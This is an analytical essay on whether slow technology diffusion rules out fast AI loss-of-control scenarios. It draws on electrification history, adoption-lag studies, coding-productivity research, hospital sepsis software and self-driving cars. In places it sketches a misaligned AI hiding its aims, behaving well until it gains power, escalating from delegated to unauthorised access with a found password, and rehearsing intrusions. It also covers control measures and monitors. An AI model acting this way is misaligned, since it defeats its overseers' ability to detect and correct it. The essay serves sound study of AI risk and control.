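# Slow adoption and diffusion as an objection to two-year AI loss-of-control scenarios

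## The objection and the scenarios it is aimed at

Technologies usually take far longer to spread through society than to invent. This spread is usually called diffusion, and a lag is the time between a capability existing and a given effect of it appearing. Critics cite such lags to object to forecasts in which people irreversibly lose control of an AI system about two years after AI begins to automate AI research. They argue that a catastrophe on that schedule is not credible because products, organisations, regulation and physical industry need decades to take up something new.

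The objection draws on the view of two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they expect AI to change work and the economy about as thoroughly as electricity and the internet did. They expect this to take decades, and they reject the idea of a sudden break.

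In a typical two-year scenario, an AI company builds a model that can do much of its researchers' work, and sets many copies of it to designing the next model. The next model does the work better, and the cycle repeats, a process called recursive self-improvement. Before long the company is running systems that outperform its own staff, who can no longer check what the systems do. The systems have developed aims that nobody intended, and they hide this. People hand them more and more to run, or the systems take what they need, and about two years after the start nobody can switch them off. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a milder form of the worry, writing that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing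 control.

The two years are the time between the start of automated research and loss of control, whenever that research starts. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expected the self-improvement loop to begin some time in the next two to ten years. The objection concerns how long the rest of the scenario would take after that, which is still a question for somebody who thinks automated research is twenty years off.

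A misaligned system is an AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. No malicious user has to be involved. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system whose actions they oppose. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), an essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, uses the phrase in a weaker sense to discuss AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests. Two-year scenarios require loss of control in the strict sense, which excludes cases where an agent escapes and its developer then shuts it down. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it.

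### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt older theories of how innovations spread, and divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision by an individual, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process through which adoption rises. If a technology is disruptive enough, firms may have to reorganise, and norms and laws may have to change, before it can spread widely. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave an example of each stage: the language model, an AI code editor, individuals creating simple apps with AI, and "extreme personalization".

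They argue that different factors slow each stage. Invention depends on hardware and on money for computing, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as when they sidelined neural networks for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. They are tentative about all this and allow that AI systems doing AI research might lift these limits.

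They are much firmer about innovation. An agent that usually books the right flight is not yet a product, and letting it learn from real mistakes costs money. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers have to learn it sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Even social media feeds, which run on quite general machine-learning models, need something like a million lines of surrounding code.

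Adoption then depends on people changing their habits. A free product can reach everybody online in a day, but people still have to rearrange their work around it and learn where it fails. Diffusion is the least predictable stage because it often requires many parties to coordinate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

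The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, illustrated the scheme with a legal research tool, an example expanded here. The invention is a new language model, which may seem very good at law from its test scores. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam takers. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a score is very weak evidence of ability in legal practice, because the exam rewards recall of subject matter, which language models do best.

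To turn a model into a legal tool, a company has to connect it to case law, stop it from inventing citations, and check whether its output is good. Checking is easy for a task like sorting enquiries by area of law, which has a right answer, but hard for drafting a filing, because competent lawyers disagree about strategy. Drafting is also the sort of task whose automation would change the profession.

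Next, a lawyer or firm has to decide to use the product. Ohm does not separate this step from diffusion, but the two camps disagree about it. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Narayanan and Kapoor generally respond to such figures by asking how long people use the product and for what. A lawyer who tidies up an email with a chatbot counts as a user just as much as one who lets it draft a brief.

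Diffusion would mean law firms adopting the tool in large numbers and then, presumably, changing how they staff and bill. Even then, clients might not gain much. According to the guide, competition in legal services is so strong that higher productivity tends to feed an arms race between the parties.

All of this plausibly explains why legal work will change slowly. But the model existed from the first stage, running on its developer's computers before any law firm had heard of it, and the developer's engineers may have been using it the whole time.

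### The objection in premises

Put as an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI has large effects on the world only through deployment.
2. Deployment is slow, and takes decades where the stakes are high.
3. So large effects, catastrophic ones included, are slow.

The objection depends little on the pace of research. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that their case for slow impact holds even if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast, because they see both benefits and risks as arising mainly from deployment. If a new capability took two years to develop, then three to turn into products and twenty-five to spread (the numbers are invented), automated research that cut development time to zero would bring the final effect forward only from year thirty to year twenty-eight. This reasoning is sound for effects that occur only after a capability has spread, but the twenty-five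 years of diffusion would not delay an effect that could occur earlier.

It is not entirely clear whether this argument is Narayanan and Kapoor's. They never set it out in these numbered steps, but its parts appear in their work. The 2025 essay links both the risks and the benefits of AI to its deployment. In Yascha Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan described bottlenecks between rising capability and its impacts, "both good and bad", and said he expected the process to take decades.

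Kapoor and Narayanan keep the economic and safety arguments separate. According to the guide, the economic argument is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion, the safety argument is that people can control AI without first aligning it, and a reader can consistently accept one without the other. In a May 2026 newsletter post, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they went further and wrote that their argument about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion but their argument about misuse does not, because an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They were writing about human attackers, and did not say in that passage whether a misaligned AI acting on its own could also bypass that process or would be slowed by it, as a law firm would.

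They also concede in a footnote to the guide that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

The objection is easy to confuse with Narayanan and Kapoor's separate claim about whether the dangerous system can exist at all. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement, members of both camps used the term "strong AGI" for AI that does virtually everything top humans do, as well or better, and faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI is a normal technology before that point, and that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would take a long feedback loop with the real world, which would proceed at its own pace. If they are right, slow deployment also slows capability,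 and the system that a two-year scenario depends on would not be built in time. The objection in its "arbitrarily fast" form is stronger and harder to defend, because it grants the capability and claims that the catastrophe would be slow anyway.

### From capability to power to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the subject, and prefer to talk about capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In their account, rising capability may give AI systems more and more power, and enough power may lead to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. That leaves two places to intervene, one between capability and power and the other between power and loss of control.

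They would break the first link by keeping even very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Many of their tools come from ordinary engineering. A system gets access only to what its task requires ("least privilege", in computer security). Monitors watch what it does, automatic cut-offs stop it when it crosses a threshold, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. The backstop is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

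They prefer this link partly because they consider the alternative, training a model to behave well, brittle. Harm, they argue, depends on context the model often lacks. For example, a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They also expect no AI to be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI help, which would make control tractable.

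Their opponents are pessimistic about the first link. They expect AI systems to become powerful whatever their keepers do, so they rely mainly on alignment, which means making systems that do not want to act against their keepers. The AI Futures Project accepts control measures as a way to gain time while AI is near human level. For more capable AI, it compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its own employees are spies.

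The two camps are closer than this makes them sound. In the joint statement published by Asterisk, they agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should give such a system enough power to cause a catastrophe. They disagree about whether withholding power will keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious on this point. In the 2025 guide, control without alignment did not seem particularly hard to them. The September 2026 essay on loss of control incidents describes the control of AI agents as an unsolved problem that people will manage only if they invest enough in it.

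Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This exclusion is important because the AI Futures Project names the military as one of the three adopters that matter most in its scenario, along with AI companies and the government. Their normal-technology view therefore includes no estimate of the lag in military adoption.

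### What counts as deployment

Both premises depend on the word "deployment", which people use in at least three senses. A company deploys a model externally when it sells the model or releases it to the public, and internally when its own staff use it for work. In the loosest sense, a model is deployed once it has any live connection to outside systems, such as web access, a cloud account or somebody else's code repository.

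The argument is valid only if "deployment" means the same thing throughout, and how plausible each premise is depends on which meaning is used. If deployment means sale to the public, the evidence that it is slow is strongest, but the first premise becomes the claim that a model cannot do enormous harm unless it is sold. If it means any outside connection, the first premise is almost trivially true, since a program needs some connection to affect anything outside itself, but the second premise becomes the claim that connecting a model to something is slow, and an engineer can do that in an afternoon. If it means internal deployment, both premises need evidence about AI companies in particular. The AI Futures Project thinks that worries about diffusion are much weaker there, because the companies face little regulation and their staff are very good at using AI.

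Narayanan and Kapoor's own wording shows how easily deployment and diffusion can be confused. In the guide, they write that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed. Later they insist that "deployment is not diffusion", because companies now put new capabilities in front of users almost instantly, while actual use spreads slowly. These two statements don't establish that any risk will develop slowly. That would also require showing that the risk depends on diffusion rather than just deployment.

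In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical settings long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it before it is given anything important to do. This would support the objection, but a system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of deception as an engineering problem, though an important one, and expect advances in AI to help detect it.

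This argument concerns delegated access, meaning power over systems or decisions that people knowingly hand to an AI. It applies much less to unauthorised access, meaning power over systems that an AI obtains without permission. Delegated access can quickly lead to unauthorised access. For example, a company might give a coding agent an account on its servers, and the agent might then find an administrator's password in an old file and use it. The growth of delegated access depends on how fast people come to trust AI or stop checking it, while the growth of unauthorised access depends on the agent's skill and on other people's security. To limit unauthorised access, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on better defences, such as hardened infrastructure, which people also have to adopt.

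There are two ways to read the historical record of slow adoption. On the narrow reading, lags delay only AI's economic impact, meaning its effects on productivity, employment and how firms are organised. On the broad reading, they also delay an AI's acquisition of power, and so push back the date at which anyone could lose control. The objection to two-year scenarios depends on the broad reading, which no amount of evidence for the narrow reading can establish. The relevance of any particular lag therefore depends on what exactly was slow, and whether a misaligned system running inside an AI company would have had to wait for it.

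## Electricity and generative AI: how long an economy takes to change

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example of a slow technology is factory electrification, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that electric dynamos, or generators, were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. The phrase adapts a remark the economist Robert Solow made about computers in 1987, when firms were buying them in large numbers but American productivity growth had almost stopped. Economists could not agree on why. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) replied that the United States had been through something similar with electricity.

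### Why the factories waited

Electricity spread through industry slowly at first and then quite fast. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, dates Edison's first central stations to 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors still made up well under half of one percent of the mechanical horsepower in American manufacturing. Their share reached about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, put it at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Homes were no quicker to adopt electricity, and according to David only 3% had electric lighting in 1899.

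Productivity growth followed roughly the same timetable. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the capital and labour used to produce it, grew by less than 1% a year in US manufacturing for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industrial groups, so David and Wright look for causes common to nearly all of manufacturing.

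One cause was the way factories used their motors. In a factory that ran on steam or water, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Early electrification mostly kept this arrangement. Under "group drive", a motor turned one section of shafting, which drove a cluster of machines, and owners often added the motors to their existing equipment.

The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Wires can go almost anywhere, so engineers could now place machines on a single floor in the order the work was done, with materials moving through the building in a line. The buildings could be lighter, because the walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafting. Factories could also now make changes in one department without shutting down the whole plant.

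To get all this, an owner more or less needed a new factory, and it did not pay to scrap a sound old one. Purchased electricity was also fairly expensive until 1914–17, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. That fall depended on bigger power stations and on political changes that let the utilities escape regulation by town governments. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the opportunity to build new factories.

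Electrification also changed work. Disruption was costly in an electrified plant, so employers placed more value on reliable, long-serving staff. Workers who controlled the power to their own machines could use more discretion. Narayanan and Kapoor add that firms had to hire and train differently, and could learn how only by experiment. David argues more generally that a technology with uses across most of the economy needs new facilities and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits before its benefits appear, and that these usually take decades to put in place.

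However, the forty years do not cleanly measure any of this, because David and Wright do not credit electricity alone for the productivity surge of the 1920s. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers responded by raising their hiring standards and keeping workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and these labour market changes, two largely independent developments that coincided in a favourable economy. The wait would presumably have been longer if the economy had slumped in the 1920s, and it might have been shorter if power had been cheap in 1900.

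Replacing buildings and working methods across thousands of firms was slow, and the results then took time to appear in national statistics. Individual factories had working motors throughout this period. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts the first use of an electric motor in a factory 45 years before 1929, or about 1884, some 35 years before motors supplied half of factory power. Ford's Highland Park plant was using both group and unit drive just before the First World War, well before the productivity surge.

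### Forty-five years, on average

One case may not be typical, but Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

An adoption lag, in their sense, is the time between a technology's invention and when a country starts using it. It excludes the time the technology then takes to spread inside that country. They infer the starting date from the shape of the later data. Use tends to grow quickly just after a technology arrives and more slowly afterwards, so a country whose growth is still slowing sharply probably started later than one whose growth rate has already levelled off. For steam and motor ships, this gives a starting date of 1813 for the United States, 25 years after the first American steamboat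 patent, and 1959 for Nigeria.

The method often fails. The paper's earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), had enough data on 1,278 combinations of country and technology, but nearly a third of the estimates put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 estimates, with a median lag of 35 years and a mean of 47, which a tail of very late adopters pulls up. Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and this trend was about the same before and after 1950.

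*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

Those last two numbers are less of a reason to expect AI to spread quickly than they seem. The lag for 4G starts at its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, whereas the 37-year lag for electric cars starts at a General Motors prototype in 1973, and the 56-year lag for solar power starts at the first silicon cell in 1954. The 4G figure also counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor rightly insist that availability is different from use. Lags have probably been getting shorter for two hundred years,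 but 4G is weak evidence that they are now down to two years.

All these averages have a more serious limitation as evidence about two-year scenarios. They give the country where a technology first worked the same weight as each of more than a hundred others, so a mean of 45 years largely measures how long most countries waited for a technology already in use elsewhere.

### Change that the statistics miss

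Some of the delay in productivity may come from how statisticians measure it. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also have to redesign processes, write software and train people, and national accounts record these investments badly or not at all. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this affects measured productivity.

In an invented example, a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a month. The firm moves ten of them off production to reorganise the work around a new system. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by a tenth, although the ten are building something valuable. Later they return to production, and output rises to 115. Measured productivity now rises too much, because nobody counts the redesigned process as an input. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

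Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to US data on computer hardware and software, and concluded that true productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level. In their 2018 working paper, they found that the effect was substantial for software, smaller for computer hardware, and still small but growing for AI.

The J-curve supports part of the normal-technology view, because it explains why productivity statistics can be disappointing for years even when a technology is useful. It also makes those statistics a poor guide to change inside firms, because firms can reorganise a good deal before measured productivity rises.

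### Generative AI: more code, fewer products

Narayanan and Kapoor used figures from August 2024 to argue that generative AI was also spreading more slowly than people thought. In the survey they cited, 40% of American adults used it, but most of them so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures are now out of date, but intensity of use is still the right thing to measure.

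They also disputed a popular comparison with the personal computer. Generative AI had reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while PCs had reached 20% in three years. But PCs were expensive, while a chatbot could be free, and PC buyers may have used their machines for many more hours. They thought generative AI might even have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use.

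Software development is the best place to look for a faster pace, because many developers took up the tools early and their work leaves detailed records. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, used a classifier to spot AI-generated functions in more than 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI was writing 29% of US developers' Python functions. The estimated increase in output, measured in online code contributions, was just 3.6%.

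More recent work has found much larger gains for individual developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code.

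The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI tools and when. They compared each developer's output before and after that person started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive before they started.

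Almost nothing changed on the date of the announcement, but the company approached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with experience, doubling after roughly nine months of use. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces. The gain was about the same for junior and senior staff. It was concentrated in code repositories created since 2022 and barely present in the oldest ones. This is a little like electrification, where factories gained most once their owners could build from scratch.

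These results are probably close to the best case, because the company paid for AI tools without limits and actively encouraged their use. He and colleagues suggest treating the effects as an upper bound. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. There are also further steps between a merged pull request and a product that people use.

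The change in code review matters more for loss of control. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more of the changes than people were, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, so quality did not obviously suffer. But the company took ten months to double its output and rather less time to hand much of its checking to machines, so delegated access can apparently grow faster than the economic benefits that motivate it.

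*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 working paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, tracks software development closer to the point where customers receive the product. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, along with records of their AI use. The paper studies three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which finishes the line a developer is typing; interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work alone on an assigned task. Its method is a matched event study, which follows people around the date they start using a tool and compares them with similar people who have not.

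Coding activity, measured in saved changes ("commits"), rose by 40% with autocomplete, by a cumulative 140% with interactive agents and by 180% with autonomous agents. The gains were smaller at later stages of development. According to MIT Sloan's summary, 180% more coding came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Developers also added more apps to the popular app stores, but total downloads did not rise to match. IT Brew reported an even wider gap for interactive agents alone, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

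Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can take the place of the other, is only 0.25. A simple formula shows how severe that is. Suppose that AI effort *A* and human effort *H* contribute to finished software with equal weights:

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying AI effort by ten while human effort stays the same raises output by about 26%, and unlimited AI effort would add almost nothing more. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, so the closeness of this figure to the 30% rise in releases means little.

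This is good evidence for the narrow reading of the lags, that they delay AI's economic impact. Even in a trade that has adopted AI enthusiastically, most of the extra work has not reached users. But the estimate depends on people still doing the remaining steps. The company that turned to automated review had partly automated one of them, and an AI able to do them all would face a different limit.

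The study is much weaker evidence for the broad reading, that the same lags delay an AI's acquisition of power. A software business needs releases and downloads to get customers, but a misaligned system on its developer's computers could write code and run it there without publishing anything. App-store data also cannot show whether human bottlenecks slow research inside an AI company.

### The first user and the median user

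Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve called the logistic. As Fink and colleagues recount, the practice goes back to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted such curves to the share of American cornfields planted with hybrid seed. If everybody adopts in the end, the formula is

share of adopters = 1 / (1 + e^(−*rt*))

where *t* is the number of years since half of the population adopted and *r* is the growth rate, which sets how steep the curve is. While adoption is rare, the number of users grows by about *r* a year, and growth slows as fewer people are left to convert.

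Suppose a technology takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds (adopters divided by non-adopters) rises by *r* every year. The odds are 1 to 9 at the start and 9 to 1 at the end, so 30*r* = 2 × ln 9, and *r* is about 0.146, or 14.6% a year.

This curve fits the electrification of American factories fairly well if its midpoint is 1919. The last column of the table gives the figures from David and from David and Wright.

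| Year | Share on the 30-year curve | Electric share of factory power |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1.2% | well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | 5% | about 5% |
| 1904 | 10% | 11% |
| 1919 | 50% | just over 50% |
| 1929 | 81% | nearly 80% |

The logistic curve fits poorly at the very beginning, and the historical figures measure shares of horsepower, whereas the formula describes numbers of users. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that diffusion doesn't follow a logistic curve when it is measured by how intensively people use a technology. But the curve is good enough to show what a thirty-year diffusion looks like to people at different points on it.

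At the 1% mark the odds are 1 to 99, so the user there has the technology about 31 years (ln 99 / 0.146) before the median user. In a population of a thousand firms, ten would have had it for three decades or more by the time half of them did. The same curve can therefore describe a technology that took thirty years to spread and one that some firms had thirty years early.

Slower diffusion widens this gap. If the technology took ten years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, the user at the 1% mark would adopt it about ten and a half years before the median user. If it took sixty years, the lead would be about 63 years. As long as the date of the earliest adoption stays the same, slower diffusion means that the median user adopts later.

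The curve also cannot be used to date the earliest adoption. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it gives a date for any fraction of the population, however small. On the thirty-year curve, adoption reaches one in a million 94 years before the median. For factory motors, that would be 1825, decades before anyone had built a power station. The actual date depends on when the technology first worked and who had it then. The first user of a new language model is normally the company that trained it.

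A reasonable reply is that having a technology early doesn't mean getting much out of it early. The first factories with electric motors kept their shafts and belts, and gained little. An AI company with a powerful new model might likewise need years to reorganise before the model could do anything decisive, and a misaligned model might be limited by the same clumsy arrangements.

That could be true, but a diffusion lag would not be evidence for it, because the lag describes a whole population and an early user has to make only its own changes. Ford could lay out Highland Park without waiting for other manufacturers to rebuild. The company that He and colleagues studied needed ten months, while the wider software industry was still turning a lot of extra code into rather few extra products. A system seeking power might need less reorganisation than a car factory, or it might need things that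 nobody can supply quickly, such as machines and laboratories. The answer depends on what that particular system still lacks.

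## Hospital software, self-driving cars and AI laws: checks at the point of sale or use

Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because reorganising them was slow and expensive. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give a further reason for delay in fields such as medicine, criminal justice and driving, where a mistake can kill somebody or put them in prison. Buyers and regulators in these fields want evidence that a system is safe, and collecting it takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" on highly consequential uses of AI, and predict that these uses will continue to spread slowly.

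These checks are more promising evidence for the broad reading of the adoption lags than electricity was. A misaligned system needs power, and permission to make consequential decisions is one form of power. If institutions reliably withhold that permission until a system has proved itself, a misaligned system has to wait for it.

### Epic's sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague, so hospitals want a warning. The American company Epic makes medical records software that serves 54% of US patients, according to a statement by its chief executive cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The software includes a program that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes.

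Epic claimed an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. This is the probability that the program scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5.

Epic's accuracy figures were too high, largely because of two choices about data. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The program also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00, and the patient's score jumps at 2:15. In a test on old records, the jump can count as a correct prediction, even though it would tell the doctor nothing new on the ward. Narayanan and Kapoor call this using "a feature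 from the future" and say the information would be missing in real use, though more exactly it would arrive too late to help.

Researchers at Michigan checked the program against nearly 40,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the official ones and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The area under the curve fell to 0.63. The program missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, about two thirds, and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. About one in eight flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. Doctors and nurses who get that many false alarms tend to ignore them.

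A failure like this could slow adoption. A hospital that knows about it will want to test the next program on its own patients, because another hospital's results are a poor substitute. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems, over 227,091 patient encounters. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. The new version performed better than the old one on the same patients, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84. But at the settings that caught 60% of cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

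Hospitals' behaviour fits the theory less well, because the safety check came after adoption and many hospitals then did not act on it. Hundreds installed the first version before anybody had published a proper outside test, and Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them. Hospitals were much slower to replace the first version. Epic released the second in 2022, and in August 2025 it reported 95 organisations using it, while more than 100 still used the original.

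Some hospitals may have had reasons to keep using Epic's warnings. According to MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose doctors could see the warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. The source is MetroHealth's own press release, but it describes a peer-reviewed study. Even a mediocre predictor may be useful if it prompts a busy doctor to look again.

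The case is also an odd example for Narayanan and Kapoor, who blame errors that are hard to catch in complex models. Epic's first version was a form of logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The better second version used a more complex method, gradient-boosted trees.

### Old statistics with a lot of authority

For broader evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on an earlier review, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). It searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for uses of machine learning that predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. It found 47, including programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will repay or a child is at risk of maltreatment. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay rounds this to about 50 and adds that most use regression on a few hand-picked variables.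 Few use more complex methods such as random forests, and none use transformers, the kind of model behind chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI diffusion in these areas "lags decades behind innovation", and name safety as a major reason.

The count includes some applications that may never have reached the public, because a use qualified if it had a data-science contest or if an academic paper suggested it. A more serious problem is that organisations may have kept the old methods because newer ones often predict little better, as the review itself says. An organisation isn't really lagging if it declines a more complicated tool that has almost no benefit. COMPAS, a program that courts use to assess defendants, had access to 137 variables, and researchers nearly matched its accuracy with a simple formula that used two. The credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models beat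 regression only slightly, and kept regression because people could interpret it.

Institutions also give these old methods a great deal of formal authority. The lender Upstart says that its software makes more than 75% of its loan decisions without human involvement. The maker of Velogica, a life insurance program, claims that it needs human underwriters for less than 5% of applications. In the worst case Wang and colleagues describe, the Netherlands began using an algorithm in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. It wrongly accused 30,000 parents and left families with enormous debts, and the prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned over it.

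So institutions in these fields have been slow to adopt newer methods, but they have sometimes delegated decisions quickly and on poor evidence. The quick delegation matters more for loss of control. An official's preference for regression would not delay a misaligned system seeking delegated access if the same official was willing to delegate to whatever program was on offer. The system might still have trouble becoming the program on offer, since loan software does not choose its owner's next supplier.

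### Two decades of road tests

Self-driving cars fit the safety argument much better. Engineers improve the software, test it in slightly harder conditions, collect data, and repeat. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, ran a similar loop by playing against itself and mastered chess in hours. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the loop for cars took over two decades because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last.

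In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, self-driving car companies that hurried did badly. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that better safety led to commercial success, and that regulators played a small but useful part through the threat of taking licences away.

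The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs far more data than a person does, and that future AI may not. This is a fair point about learning, although the comparison leaves out the teenager's sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. It does not address the time needed to prove that the car is safe.

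Human drivers in America have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If an automated car were equally dangerous, its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−*n*/100,000,000). That chance falls below 5% at about 300 million miles, at which point a clean record is decent evidence that the car is safer. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need six years to cover that distance. Better data efficiency wouldn't shorten this, but simulation or counting minor crashes as well might.

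Passengers and the regulator need those 300 million miles. A misaligned system running on its developer's computers needs them only if its plan requires people to trust it with cars. It would still face a reliability problem. An AI that can usually break into a server, but fails one time in ten and leaves traces, is unlikely to do it fifty times unnoticed. It cannot rehearse a whole takeover, but it could rehearse parts of one, since it can write and test software without putting anybody at risk. Its position is therefore closer to AlphaZero's for the digital steps and to Waymo's for anything that depends on how people react.

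### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

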